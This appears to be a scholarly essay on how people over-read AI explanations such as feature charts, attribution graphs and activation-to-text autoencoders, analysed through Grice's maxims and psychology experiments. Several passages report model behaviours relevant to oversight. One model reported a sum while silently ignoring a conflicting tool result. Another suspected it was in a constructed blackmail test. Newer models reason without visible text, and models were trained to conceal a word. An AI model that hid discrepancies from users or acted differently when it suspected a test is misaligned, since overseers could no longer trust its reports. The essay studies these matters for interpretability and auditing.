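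The automated checks can share this bias. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses a language model to filter out poor labels, and instructs it to treat the most strongly activated words in each example as the primary evidence and weaker activations as supporting evidence. The instructions also discourage vague labels such as "things" and "terms". This is sensible, but a vague label may be accurate if the weak activations are varied.

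Researchers know that the page shows the strongest examples, and many of them wrote the software that selects those examples. On a Gricean account, this knowledge should cancel any inference that the examples are typical because a cooperative teacher would choose typical ones. If researchers still take the examples as typical, a more likely cause is that they are simply generalising from what they have seen.

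The choice of text matters too. Shone and Dunlap say researchers lost interest in neurons partly because Bolukbasi and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations of a neuron change with the dataset. For example, a neuron's strongest examples might all be about rivers in an encyclopaedia and all about crying in a collection of song lyrics. A researcher who saw only one of these sets would seem to have clear evidence for a simple label, and would have no reason to doubt it.

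Relying on strong examples is reasonable because weak activations may not matter much. When Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in each run of the model, its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also found that the more strongly a neuron fires, the more the model depends on it and the more precisely they can describe it. So a label that fits only the strong cases may describe most of what a neuron contributes. That helps someone studying how the model generally works, but is less reassuring for an auditor looking for rare behaviour, because a small average increase in error can include a large increase in a few cases.

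### Circuit diagrams

An attribution graph is a diagram of how features combined to produce one piece of output. Each box is a feature, and each arrow stands for an estimate of how much one feature affected another feature or the output. The full graph would be too large to read, so researchers drop the weaker arrows and group similar features.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses a circuit diagram to investigate a strange error by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A user asked the model to work out a sum with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. In the diagram, an "ends in 91" feature outweighed an "ends in 92" feature. The first came from an answer the model had worked out while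 reading the question, and the second came from the tool's output.

A diagram like this can lead readers to infer that it is complete, just as the loan applicant's chart did. Suppose it has four arrows into the answer, each carrying 10% of the total influence, and the researchers dropped 60 others that carried 1% each. The diagram shows the four strongest arrows, but they account for only 40% of the influence. A reader who takes it as the whole mechanism will be wrong, even though every arrow is accurate.

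The diagram also depends on its labels. If a chain has five boxes, each label has an 80% chance of fitting the case at hand, and the errors are independent, the chance that all five labels fit is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A coherent story is weak evidence that the labels are right if a person grouped and named the features with a story in mind, though it may seem like stronger evidence to the reader.

The graph for 491 also covers only one prompt, so it can't show what the model does with a harder sum or when a tool returns a less surprising wrong answer. Readers may generalise anyway, especially if they assume that researchers publish typical examples. Suppose a team tries 100 prompts, gets a readable diagram for 40 and publishes the best three. Unless the team also reports the 60 failures, a reader who relies on the maxim of Quantity will conclude that the method usually works.

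### From activations to sentences

Newer methods skip the labels and turn activations directly into prose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built theirs, the natural language autoencoder, out of two language models. The first receives a list of activations, *h*, and writes a description, *z*. The second reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activations, giving R(*z*). Training rewards both for making this error small:

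error = ‖h − R(z)‖²

This is the squared distance between the original list of numbers and the rebuilt one. The formula doesn't reward descriptions for being true or even readable. They are readable mainly because the two models are first trained on ordinary summaries that another Claude model wrote, and the style of those summaries survives the later training. A penalty for drifting too far also helps. After training, the rebuilt activations capture 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals, so the text leaves out a fair amount.

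Descriptions of this kind make many false claims about the text the model was reading, and the rate stays roughly flat during training. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a specific source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage never mentioned. The formula helps explain this error, since naming a famous Korean chronicle may help the second model rebuild activations about Korean history whether or not the chronicle appears in the passage. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce such errors, suggests that they may also come from the describing model's expectations about what text usually contains.

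Readers draw conclusions from full sentences that they wouldn't draw from a list of feature scores. When a sentence names a particular book, readers expect the writer to have evidence for naming it, by the maxim of Quality, whereas a score of 0.7 beside "Korean history" doesn't refer to any particular book. People also tend to trust specific details, since a witness who gives the exact time has usually looked at a clock. That habit misleads readers of these descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme of a text were true more often than claims about specific details. They advise reading the descriptions for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring words.

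Sentences can also make a matter of degree sound like a choice. In the rigged-tool case, the researchers took the descriptions to suggest that the model had used its own answer instead of the tool's. The attribution graph showed that it had used both, giving more weight to its own.

The sentences are written by a second model, whose training rewarded it for helping to rebuild a list of numbers, but readers are most tempted to conclude that they are the first model's own thoughts. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a public announcement of the method, has the subtitle "Turning Claude's thoughts into text" and says that earlier tools "don't speak for themselves". In a safety test where the first model had the chance to blackmail an engineer, one description included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". A reader will naturally treat this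 as the first model's testimony.

The descriptions can still be informative. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet ending in "grab it", and the description of its activations suggested that it was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". They edited the description to be about a mouse, converted the edit back into activations and added it to the model. The model changed its rhyme to match about half the time. When Opus 4.6 began answering English prompts in Russian, descriptions suggested that it had taken the user for a native Russian speaker, and the researchers later found faulty training data that would explain this.

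*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports evidence against the objection that the describing model in such methods may just be restating the text around the activation. It tested three versions of a model, each trained to conceal a different word. The describing model read activations from all three on identical text and gave three different answers, so it must have been using information from the activations.

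Claims about what a model believes are much harder to check than claims about the text it was reading, and the measurements of false claims cover only claims about the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested claims about beliefs indirectly. Descriptions suggested that the model suspected a test more often in real tests than in ordinary use, and less often when the researchers made the test more realistic. We would expect both patterns if the descriptions were accurate, but a single description can still be ambiguous, because a sentence about "evaluation" may mean that the model suspects a test or only that tests are the topic. The measure flagged two of 50 ordinary coding conversations, and both were about designing evaluations.

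These studies measured how well labels, diagrams and sentences match the model, not what researchers conclude from them, so the claims here about specialist readers are predictions. To test them, an experimenter could give one group of researchers a descriptive paragraph and another group the same content as a list of themes with scores, then ask both groups which statements about the model the evidence supports. If researchers give sentences extra weight because they sound like testimony, the group that read the paragraph should accept more unsupported statements, especially specific statements and statements about beliefs.

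Anthropic already uses this kind of output, including in its audit of Opus 4.6 before release. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that auditors use the descriptions to generate hypotheses and then check them with other methods. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. People who read only what a model writes may therefore catch fewer problems, which is a reason to expect more demand for tools that inspect activations directly.

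## Whether people treat a machine's explanation as a cooperative speaker's choice

The applicant's conclusion about the four missing inputs depends on the assumption that somebody chose her two bars with her in mind. An implicature requires a speaker who could have said something else. Several people and programs help produce an AI explanation, and some of them make far fewer choices than a reader might suppose.

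### Who might be speaking

The program that drew the chart sorts six contributions by size and prints the two largest. It could not have printed a third, so it can't have meant anything by stopping at two. Its output is still evidence, because if the applicant knows the rule, she can conclude that no omitted input moved her score by more than 6 points, just as she can conclude from a thermometer that it is cold outside.

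The interface designer did choose to show two bars, but she chose once, for everybody. Suppose she studied 1,000 past refusals and found that in 900 of them the applicant would have got the loan without the two largest deductions. She could then show two bars to mean that these inputs usually made the difference. An applicant who understood this could be 90% confident that they made the difference in her own refusal. The designer was being cooperative, but she knew nothing about the applicant in the example, who is one of the exceptions.

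The lender sends the chart in its own name, and people ordinarily take a company's letter as the company's statement. The staff who approved the wording can mean something by it, including things they left unstated. But they may have approved the template years ago and never seen her case.

A language model that explains the refusal in a chat window looks more like a speaker than any chart does, because it writes different words for each applicant and could have written others. It is harder to say whether it can mean anything by them. In *Honesty and Its Limits*, Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026) approach this question by distinguishing trusting someone from merely relying on them. In an example they take from the philosopher Annette Baier, Kant's neighbours use his regular habits as a clock. If he sleeps in one day, they may be disappointed, but he hasn't let them down. Nejati-Mehr and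 colleagues connect honesty with trust, so they think the term applies only to systems that it makes sense to treat as persons, and they leave open whether any AI system could qualify. If the lender's model doesn't, the applicant should treat its omissions as the neighbours treat Kant's habits, and ask how often it has left out something that mattered.

Her actual conclusion will depend on who she thinks is speaking, even if she is wrong about that. She may think the speaker is a person behind the machine. Rao, Wu and Cai (2025), in *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance*, describe earlier research in which people found irony from a simple AI system about as ironic and intentional as irony from a human. Rao and colleagues suggest that people may have treated the machine as an extension of its programmer.

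She can over-read the refusal even if she is unsure that a speaker chose its wording. When the refusal mentions only income, she puts the probability that income alone counted at 75% if she is certain that a cooperative speaker chose the word, and at 50% if she knows that a program prints it regardless. If she thinks these two sources equally likely, the chance of seeing only "income" when both inputs counted is the average of 1/3 and 1, which is 2/3. She then arrives at 60%, which is still higher than the 50% she would give if she knew that a program printed the word.

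### The same words from a different source

The most direct way to test this assumption is to keep a message the same and change what people believe about its source. The best-known attempt started from a 1973 study by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They told people that a man came from a group of engineers and lawyers, gave them a short sketch of his personality, and asked how likely he was to be an engineer. People relied on the sketch and largely ignored how many engineers were in the group.

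In *Base-rates, representativeness, and the logic of conversation*, Schwarz, Strack and colleagues (1991) suspected that people used the sketch because the experimenter had offered it to them. The team included Hilton, who argued that explanation is a form of conversation. They recruited 44 students at an open day in Heidelberg and told them that Hans K. came from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. All the students read that Hans was careful and conservative, took no interest in politics, and liked sailing and mathematical puzzles.

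Half of the participants believed that a person had written this sketch, and the other half believed a computer had drawn the sentences at random from a file on Hans K. The experimenters also described the task as either a psychology problem that psychologists were good at or a statistics problem that statisticians were good at. The table shows the average estimate of the chance that Hans K. was an engineer.

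| Presented as | Sketch written by a person | Sentences drawn by a computer |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology problem | 76% | 40% |
| Statistics problem | 55% | 74% |

In the top row, attributing the sketch to a computer instead of a psychologist closed nearly four-fifths of the gap between people's estimates and the 30% that the group's make-up suggests. The sketch was the same in both cases, so people seem to have relied on it partly because they thought a psychologist had picked out what mattered.

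The bottom row shows the opposite pattern. Schwarz and colleagues suggest that people who were thinking about statistics considered a random sample representative and therefore worth using. With 11 people in each group, the difference within that row could be due to chance, but the contrast between the two rows was clearly significant. People therefore considered whether the computer's way of selecting sentences suited the task, rather than simply distrusting the computer.

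The experiment has two weaknesses as a guide to AI explanations. The psychologist's sketch was a typed paragraph, while the computer's was a printout with a number beside each sentence, so the layout may have affected how seriously people took each sketch. More importantly, the computer picked at random, whereas a feature-importance program picks the largest contributions. The students' estimates show how people respond when they think nobody selected the content for a reason, and people might respond differently to a machine that selects well.

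Jon Krosnick, Fan Li and Darrin Lehman separated those two ideas in 1990 with the same kind of problem but no machine. People gave more weight to the numbers of engineers and lawyers when that information came after the sketch than when it came before, perhaps because listeners expect a speaker to build up to the important part. The order mattered less when the researchers told people it was random. Only the belief in a deliberate choice had changed, which supports the Gricean reading of the Heidelberg result.

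Both studies concern information that people received, but the applicant's problem is with information she did not receive. The closest experiment on such omissions was done with preschool children. In 2011 Elizabeth Bonawitz and colleagues gave them a toy with four functions, including a squeak that sounded when someone pulled a tube. Some children watched an adult deliberately demonstrate the squeak. They then played with the toy for less time and discovered fewer of its other functions than children who saw the adult set off the squeak by accident, or who saw her begin the same demonstration and then break off. The children seem to have reasoned that a teacher who knew of other functions would have shown them.

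The interrupted demonstration is especially useful because the adult was as knowledgeable and helpful as in the complete one but had no chance to go on. A chart with room for only two bars limits its designer in much the same way, and an applicant who knew about the limit should keep looking for other causes, as those children did.

Adults also interpret what a speaker says or leaves out differently depending on what they believe about the speaker. Wu and Cai (2026), in *A model of rational interlocutors*, review a study in which someone looks in a refrigerator and reports bananas and apples but not the pears. When the speaker was not a native speaker, people were about twice as likely to attribute the omission to inability instead of unwillingness. They also describe an experiment in which listeners hear "pick up the tall cup." Listeners normally look at a tall cup sooner if there is a short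 one beside it, because "tall" would otherwise be unnecessary. They showed no sign of this when they believed the speaker had an impairment affecting language and heard the speaker mislabel objects and add needless detail.

That last effect disappeared when the researchers didn't describe the impairment and the speaker only added needless detail. Wu and Cai conclude that people adjust to a speaker when they have a clearly established belief about that speaker. If so, the words "generated automatically" at the foot of a chart may not change how anyone reads it.

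### Machines as conversational partners

None of the experiments above used an explanation of an AI system's decision, and in most of them the speaker was human. Research on machines as speakers is more recent, and its results are mixed.

For *Human-AI Interactions Through A Gricean Lens* (2021), Panfili, Duman and colleagues invited 23 people who used Amazon's voice assistant Alexa at home to talk to it in a laboratory. The researchers, most of them Amazon employees, recorded 2,279 exchanges. Participants rated most of Alexa's answers from 1 to 5 and explained some of their ratings. The researchers marked answers that might have violated a maxim.

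| Maxim | Possible violations | Average rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | 471 | 2.86 |
| Quantity | 135 | 4.15 |
| Manner | 109 | 3.56 |
| Quality | 7 | 4.71 |

Participants disliked irrelevant answers most. They complained when Alexa gave too little information, but hardly ever when it gave too much. When one participant asked about restaurants in Paris, Alexa said the first one was 4,997.6 miles away. A friend in Seattle who gave that answer would seem to be joking about the length of the journey. The participant rated the answer 4 and made no comment. On Grice's account, a listener should look for a reason behind such needless precision, and this participant apparently didn't. But ratings measure satisfaction, and the researchers did not systematically ask what people had inferred.

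One participant did make something like the completeness inference. She asked three times who held the home-run record for the Seattle Mariners baseball team, got no answer, and decided that the statistic might not exist. Her conclusion depends on Alexa having access to the facts, and hardly at all on Alexa trying to help. Many participants thought Alexa was searching the internet, and someone who believes a search is exhaustive can infer from its failure that the information doesn't exist, without treating the search engine as a conversational partner.

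Rao and colleagues tested implicature more directly, using irony. Their 59 participants, all native speakers of Mandarin, read short exchanges. In one, a person who has eaten fried chicken all day gets the reply "You eat so healthily!" The same replies came from another person for 30 participants and from an AI companion for the other 29. Afterwards, participants said whether each mismatched reply was ironic, polite, a misunderstanding or something else.

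Participants interpreted the AI's replies as ironic significantly less often than a person's. Electrical recordings from the scalp also showed weaker responses to the AI's ironic replies at two stages of reading, one of which researchers associate with rejecting a literal meaning. Wu and Cai note that irony was still the most common interpretation for both sources. People seem to attribute some intention to communicate to an AI, but less than they attribute to a person.

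Das, Demberg and Feit (2026), in *Must AI Spell It Out?*, similarly report that people read less into an ambiguous message when they believed it came from ChatGPT rather than an adult, although they rated ChatGPT's ability to communicate this way highly. According to Hota and Jokinen (2025), in *Implicature in Interaction*, Nishihata and colleagues found that people judge indirect cues differently depending on whether an agent seems autonomous or like a tool.

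Researchers disagree about what people think a machine lacks. Wu and Cai propose that listeners estimate, among other things, how reliably a speaker's words match the intended message and how much the speaker knows. They give AI a high value for reliability (0.97 out of 1) and a low one for knowledge (0.25 out of 1), though both values are assumptions rather than measurements. On this view, readers take an AI's strange remark as a mistake because the AI may not know better, and the difference from human speakers should shrink as people come to think AI knows more. Rao and colleagues think people do not fully assume that a machine has intentions. The ChatGPT result fits their view better, since people thought the system was capable and still read less into its message.

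The disagreement matters for the loan applicant. If she thinks the lender's system knows everything about her case but isn't trying to help her, she has less reason to infer that its explanation is complete, but still some. Even a speaker who picked true statements at random might have mentioned late payments if they had affected the decision. People could therefore draw weaker implicatures from machines and still read too much into what machines leave out.

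Das and colleagues' own experiment seems to suggest that people treat a machine as a fully cooperative speaker. Their 114 participants monitored four drones on a screen of 24 changing numbers and clicked on any that became critical. Before each 17-second scene (approximately), they read a briefing on some of the problems to come. One group's assistant announced problems in full, such as "drone 3, battery low". The other group's assistant tracked what each person already knew and said only "battery low" if the briefing should make it obvious which drone was meant. People understood the short alerts almost as reliably as the full ones, responded sooner, and caught more problems overall.

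But they may not have reasoned about the assistant. Suppose the briefing leaves someone 90% sure that if a battery fails, it will be drone 3's. When she hears "battery low", she should be 90% sure that the alert is about drone 3, even if it comes from a buzzer that makes the same sound for every drone. Reasoning about a speaker would take her above 90%, because a considerate assistant would have named any other drone. Both groups dealt with a machine, and the experiment did not test whether people made this further inference.

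Studies of placebo explanations, which have the form of a reason but no content, also suggest that people can respond to an explanation without thinking much about the speaker. In 1978 Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask to go ahead of people at a photocopier. For five pages, 60% agreed to a bare request and 93% agreed when the person added "because I have to make copies". For 20 pages, the empty reason made no difference. In 2019 Malin Eiband and colleagues tested placebo explanations with 30 people and an app that recommended meals. Empty explanations seemed to produce about as much trust as real ones. Someone who expected the app to follow the maxim of Quantity should have noticed that these explanations were uninformative. Still, the study was small, and trust in an app is different from a belief about how it works.

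### The experimenter is a speaker too

Participants in a study of AI explanations are also in a conversation with the researchers, whose questions can suggest that a chart contains the answers. A heading in *Judgement in a social context* (Schwarz, 1993) sums up this attitude: "If the Experimenter Presents It, I Should Use It".

The second experiment by Schwarz and colleagues shows how subtle the suggestion can be. Forty-eight students in Illinois estimated the chance that Jack, a man from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, was an engineer. Some judged only Jack, some had first judged another man from the same group, and others had first judged Jack assuming his group contained 10 engineers and 90 lawyers.

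| What the experimenter varied | Average estimate that Jack was an engineer |
|---|---|
| The man | 73% |
| Nothing | 62% |
| The make-up of the group | 51% |

All three groups read the same sketch of Jack and gave an estimate for the same group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. They apparently inferred that the experimenter wanted them to use whatever changed between questions.

The interviews in *Explanation Navigator* used the same questions with different explanations, which may have implied that each explanation should supply its own answers. That could account for some of the rankings people produced from the ICE curves.

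Offering "cannot tell" as an answer makes this less likely but does not rule it out. Participants in the study by Xuan and colleagues seldom chose that answer. Most people have taken tests in which nearly every question had an answer, so participants may have thought that a cooperative test-writer would not make half the questions unanswerable. Cooperation with the experimenter is unlikely to explain most of the errors, because the errors persisted in the *Explanation Navigator* survey that warned people about missing information. But it may well have inflated the counts in the earlier studies.

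This differs from the more familiar worry that participants try to please researchers. *The Informative Function of Research Procedures* describes Martin Orne's proposal that people look for clues to the hypothesis so they can be good subjects. Someone who guessed that a study was about over-reading would probably choose "cannot tell" more often, which would make the problem look smaller than it is, whereas taking the questions at face value would make it look larger.

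Researchers could measure the effect by borrowing the Heidelberg method. They could tell half of the participants that a program had paired questions with charts at random, without checking whether each chart could answer its question. If those participants over-read much less than the others, the questions were causing errors that the charts alone would not.

Some of those errors would still happen outside the laboratory. If the lender puts the heading "Why we refused your application" above the two bars, the heading suggests the same thing as the interviewer's question, and the applicant has no "cannot tell" box to tick.

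### When the explainer gains from a misreading

The possible speakers so far have been indifferent or helpful, but a lender that has to justify a refusal may prefer the applicant to misunderstand the reason. If she thinks the decision depended on her income, she may blame her circumstances and not appeal. A true but selective reason is safer for the lender than a false one, which could get it into trouble if anyone checked.

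Nejati-Mehr and colleagues use the story of St Athanasius, who was rowing along a river when his persecutors came the other way and asked where the traitor Athanasius was. He replied, "Not far away", and rowed on. He believed what he said and had excellent evidence for it, so he satisfied the maxim of Quality. They still count him as dishonest because he was less informative than the exchange required. In their view, honesty in speech means following the whole Cooperative Principle, and a lender could fail that standard with a chart whose numbers were all correct.

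A reader who suspects that an explanation omits certain kinds of reason can allow for this, but probably not by enough. Suppose a lender never mentions one kind of reason, and an applicant starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that such a reason counted alongside her income. She believes that one lender in ten would always leave it out, and that the rest are ordinary cooperative speakers who would leave it out a third of the time. If the reason counted, she therefore expects it to go unmentioned with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.4. When the explanation mentions only income, she puts the probability that only income counted at 1/1.4, or 71%. The correct figure is 50%, because this lender would omit the reason whether or not it counted. Even if she suspects half of all lenders, her estimate falls only to 60%.

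How much the applicant should suspect depends on the lender's role. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues point out that a lawyer in court may keep quiet about facts that would hurt her client, provided she doesn't mislead the court. Everyone knows this is her job, so nobody should take her silence to mean there are no such facts. The applicant would infer just as little from what the lender left out if she saw it as the other side in a dispute, but a great deal if she saw it as an adviser on how to get a loan.

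This is harder to judge with a chatbot, because people use similar systems for companionship, research help and legal advice. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues argue that AI systems have no settled social role, and so no settled standard for what they should volunteer. The lender's chatbot may sound like the assistant that helped the applicant with her tax return last week, while following instructions from the company that refused her. She could easily expect it to volunteer what an adviser would, when its role is closer to that of the lender's lawyer.

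A lender could also mislead people without anyone intending it. Suppose it tries two accurate layouts and keeps the one that leads to fewer appeals. Appeals may have fallen because applicants understood their refusals better, or because they wrongly concluded that nothing beyond the stated reasons had counted. The test can't distinguish these, and the staff may never ask. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues propose adding a maxim of Consideration to Grice's. Roughly, a speaker should not assert something if she has reason to think that the listener, given what is at stake, would not rely on it if he knew her evidence. In their example, a woman has read a weather report, and a friend asks her whether it will rain on his dangerous hike. If she tells him it won't without considering what he will do with the answer, she falls short of full honesty even though she believes it. Staff who kept the layout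 without finding out why appeals had fallen would fall short by the same standard.

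## Other accounts of the same errors

The loan applicant could draw each of her false conclusions without treating the chart as something a person said to her. She might misunderstand what a bar measures, think she understands the lender's model better than she does, or see in the chart what she already believed. Each of these would explain some of the errors that Grice's maxims also explain, so the useful evidence comes from cases where the accounts predict different results.

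### Missing knowledge of the method

*Explanation Navigator* attributes over-reading to what it calls leaky explanations. The name comes from programming, where a leaky abstraction is one that people can't use correctly without knowing the inner workings it hides. An explanation is leaky when readers would have to know how the method works to tell whether a conclusion follows. Lacking that knowledge, they make an assumption and reason from it.

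Whether an explanation leaks depends on the question. An applicant can see from an ICE curve how a higher income would change the prediction without knowing how the program drew the curve. But if she wants to know which input mattered most, she needs to know that the program never measured the inputs' contributions, and she can't tell that from the curve.

The best evidence is the reasons the nine interviewees gave for their answers. They relied on rules for reading charts. One rule was that the inputs in a counterfactual's smallest set of changes are the most important. None of the rules listed in the paper mentions what a helpful explainer would have included. This is only weak evidence against the maxims as an explanation, since people usually grasp implicatures automatically and may not notice their own reasoning. The theory also predicts only that a reader will make some assumption,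 not which one. The researchers found the assumptions in the same interviews the theory is meant to explain.

An experimenter could test the two accounts against each other by teaching one group how a program draws ICE curves and telling another group that the program chose the type of chart without regard to the question. If readers make the errors because they don't know the method, only the lesson should help. If they make them because they rely on the maxim of Relation, the second group should improve even without the lesson.

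### The illusion of explanatory depth

People tend to think they understand how things work more deeply than they do, which Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. In their procedure, as described in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants rated their understanding of 48 items, such as zips and can openers, on a 7-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again, lower than before. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

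One proposed cause is that people who can name a system's main parts assume they know how it works, and a feature-importance chart gives them a list of names. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may also mistake knowing how to use a device for knowing how its parts produce its behaviour, and the question "How does this work?" can refer to either.

The study by Chromik and colleagues is the most direct evidence that this happens with AI explanations, but its results are mixed. In the original experiments, writing an explanation was enough to lower people's ratings of their own understanding. In Chromik's supervised group, the average rating fell from 4.60 to 3.95 after participants wrote down how the model worked. In the online group it fell only from 4.75 to 4.61, which could be due to chance. The online group's ratings dropped clearly only after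 participants saw how few predictions they had got right, and doing badly on a test might lower anyone's rating. This group also spent less time writing (an average of 6.7 minutes, compared with 10.9), so many may not have tried hard enough to notice the gaps in their understanding.

Explanations can increase people's feeling of understanding. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that adding text from a language model to seven types of explanation chart raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points on a 5-point scale and their trust by 0.26. The text seems to have increased trust by making people feel they understood. A designer who relied on such ratings could not tell whether people understood or only felt that they did.

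The illusion explains why the applicant stops looking for more information, but not why she concludes that late payments didn't count rather than that they did. It also doesn't require an explainer, since people can overrate their understanding of a zip that nobody has explained to them. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) reports that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion, which suggests a test. The applicant could be asked to write out how a zip works before she interprets her chart. If the illusion is behind her conclusions, she should become less sure of all of them, but if she inferred something from the lender's silence, explaining a zip gives her no reason to change her mind about it.

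Making the explainer look more expert would be a poor way to distinguish the two accounts, because both predict that it would increase over-reading. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that the illusion could grow when people overestimate how much a source knows. A Gricean listener also infers more from what a speaker leaves out when she thinks the speaker is well informed.

### Confirmation bias

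Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to give it more weight. *Explanation Navigator* suggests that it affected the interviewee who took agreement between two charts as proof that ICE curves show importance. But that inference can be reasonable. Suppose she starts with even odds that the steepest curve belongs to the most important of the six inputs. If she is right, the feature-importance chart will always rank the input with the steepest curve first. If steepness has nothing to do with importance, the chart will do so one time in six. When the charts agree, she should raise the probability that she is right to 1/(1 + 1/6), or 86%.

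Bias would show in how people respond when the charts disagree. Under her rule the charts always agree, so one mismatch should make her drop it. An experimenter could test this by showing some people charts that agree and others charts that don't. If both groups keep the rule, bias is a good explanation. The interviewee who used the curves for everything isn't a clear example of bias, because that person couldn't understand the other chart.

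Confirmation bias can't explain where the rule came from, because it only affects how people treat beliefs they already hold. It is therefore an alternative to implicature mainly as an explanation of why errors last.

### Reading the model as a person

In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) argue that people interpret AI explanations with the everyday concepts they use to explain human behaviour. They imagine a self-driving car that hits a wall. Debris on its camera makes it misread a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h, so it drives at 50 and a bump throws it off the road. People distinguish how the car read the sign (its internal representation) from what caused the misreading (the debris) and from things that affected only the outcome (the bump). People understand each part by comparing it with a contrast case, such as a clean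 camera.

An AI explanation usually leaves out at least one of these parts, and the reader may fill it in with what she would have thought in the model's place. Suppose a program rates "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as a positive review and highlights "Mexican". The reader can't tell whether the model treats the word as a nationality or a type of food, so she doesn't know whether to compare it with "Indian" or with "fish". The loan applicant may conclude that the model rates people with low incomes as unreliable, when it uses income only to estimate whether they can afford the repayments.

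Jacovi and colleagues use cases with an imagined reader, so they don't show how often real readers make these errors. There is better evidence that people tend to attribute human-like qualities to things that aren't human. Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel found in 1944 that people attribute human-like behaviour even to simple moving shapes. Upol Ehsan and colleagues found in 2021 that both computer science students with AI training and non-experts attributed human-like minds to AI systems after reading explanations, especially those in ordinary language.

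Folk concepts concern the mind of whatever made the decision, while implicature concerns the intentions of whoever explains it. In the loan chart these are separate, because a model scored the applicant and a designer chose the bars. Researchers could describe the scorer to some people as an intelligent system and to others as a fixed table of points, and separately vary whether a person or a random process chose the bars. If folk concepts cause the errors, the description of the scorer should affect them more than how the bars were chosen. Written reasoning would suit this experiment poorly because the model seems to be both the decision-maker and the explainer.

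### Comparing an explanation with one's own

Kirfel and colleagues' participants seemed to ask themselves what they would have said. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, turn a similar idea into a formula for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced an AI system's label for it. A person sees picture *x* and map *e*, and has to guess whether the system chose label *c*:

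P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) × P(c | x) / Σ p(e | c′, x) × P(c′ | x)

The sum runs over all the labels on offer. P(c | x) is the person's guess without the map, which the theory expects to match how she would label the picture herself. The other term is how likely she would be to give this map as her own explanation for the label:

p(e | c, x) = λ exp[−λ(1 − sim(e, eᴾ))]

Here eᴾ is the map that people would draw for that label, and sim measures how alike the two maps are, from 0 to 1. The number λ sets how quickly the probability falls as the maps become less alike.

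Suppose someone is 70% sure that the system labelled a picture "toaster" and 30% sure that it labelled it "quill". The map has a similarity of 0.4 to the one she would draw for a toaster and 0.8 to the one she would draw for a quill. If λ is 5, the map is e², or about 7.4, times as likely if the label was "quill" as if it was "toaster". Her probability for "quill" rises to (0.3 × 7.4)/(0.3 × 7.4 + 0.7), or 76%.

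Yang and colleagues tested this on 89 pictures, 30 of which the system had labelled correctly and 59 wrongly. Forty-one people guessed the system's labels without maps and 46 guessed with them, while other people marked the regions they thought mattered for each label. Without maps, people expected the system to give the correct label in 73% of trials. Maps made guesses about 14 percentage points more accurate when the system was wrong, and slightly less accurate when it was right.

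The formula's predicted accuracy for each picture correlated at 0.86 with people's actual accuracy. Some of that fit comes from P(c | x), since people's guesses with a map were often close to their guesses without one. But the full formula predicted their guesses better than P(c | x) alone, so including the comparison between maps improves the predictions. No other rival account has yielded such exact predictions about what people conclude from an AI explanation.

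The formula has the same structure as the pragmatic listener in the Rational Speech Act model, but the person it describes doesn't consider what else the program could have shown or whether it was trying to inform her. Suppose she learns that the program can highlight only one small patch per picture. A Gricean reader should then infer less from the unhighlighted parts. On Yang and colleagues' account, her guess shouldn't change, because the map still differs just as much from the one she would have drawn. They did not test this, and their experiment covered only saliency maps. To apply the formula to the loan chart, someone would first have to find out which bars applicants would have drawn themselves.

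### Doubts about the maxims

Specialists in pragmatics, the study of how people use language in context, have their own objections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes overgeneration (deriving implicatures that nobody hears) and also points out that similar derivations lead to different kinds of conclusion. Grice concludes from "somewhere in the South of France" that the speaker doesn't know the town, but his followers usually conclude from "some athletes smoke" that the speaker believes not all do. Since both speakers say less than they could, either argument would work for either remark.

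The maxim of Quantity can support different readings of the same explanation, which is a serious problem for a Gricean account of over-reading. A reader who sees a two-bar chart could infer that nothing else counted, or that the lender doesn't know what else counted. Whichever inference a study found, someone could derive it from the maxim afterwards.

People can also implicate things when nobody presumes they are cooperating. A defendant asked whether he was in the bank on the day of the robbery may answer, "I took my mother to the hospital that day." He implicates that he wasn't there, even if he hopes to mislead the court. So an applicant who distrusts her lender could still read an implicature into its letter.

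Grice's defenders have replied in several ways, and the philosopher Wayne Davis has answered most of them. Jennifer Saul and Mitchell Green suggested treating the theory as a norm for what a speaker *properly* implicates. Davis replies that someone who says "I ate some of the cookies" could properly mean that he ate them all, that he didn't, or that he doesn't know. Patrick Rysiew proposed that the speaker need only be *likely* to believe what he implicates, so that the listener looks for the best explanation of the remark. Davis objects that a speaker can implicate something even when the evidence doesn't favour it over the alternatives. Michael Blome-Tillmann would use Grice's derivation only to check whether something is an implicature, not to predict it, but the check isn't much use because it accepts implicatures nobody makes.

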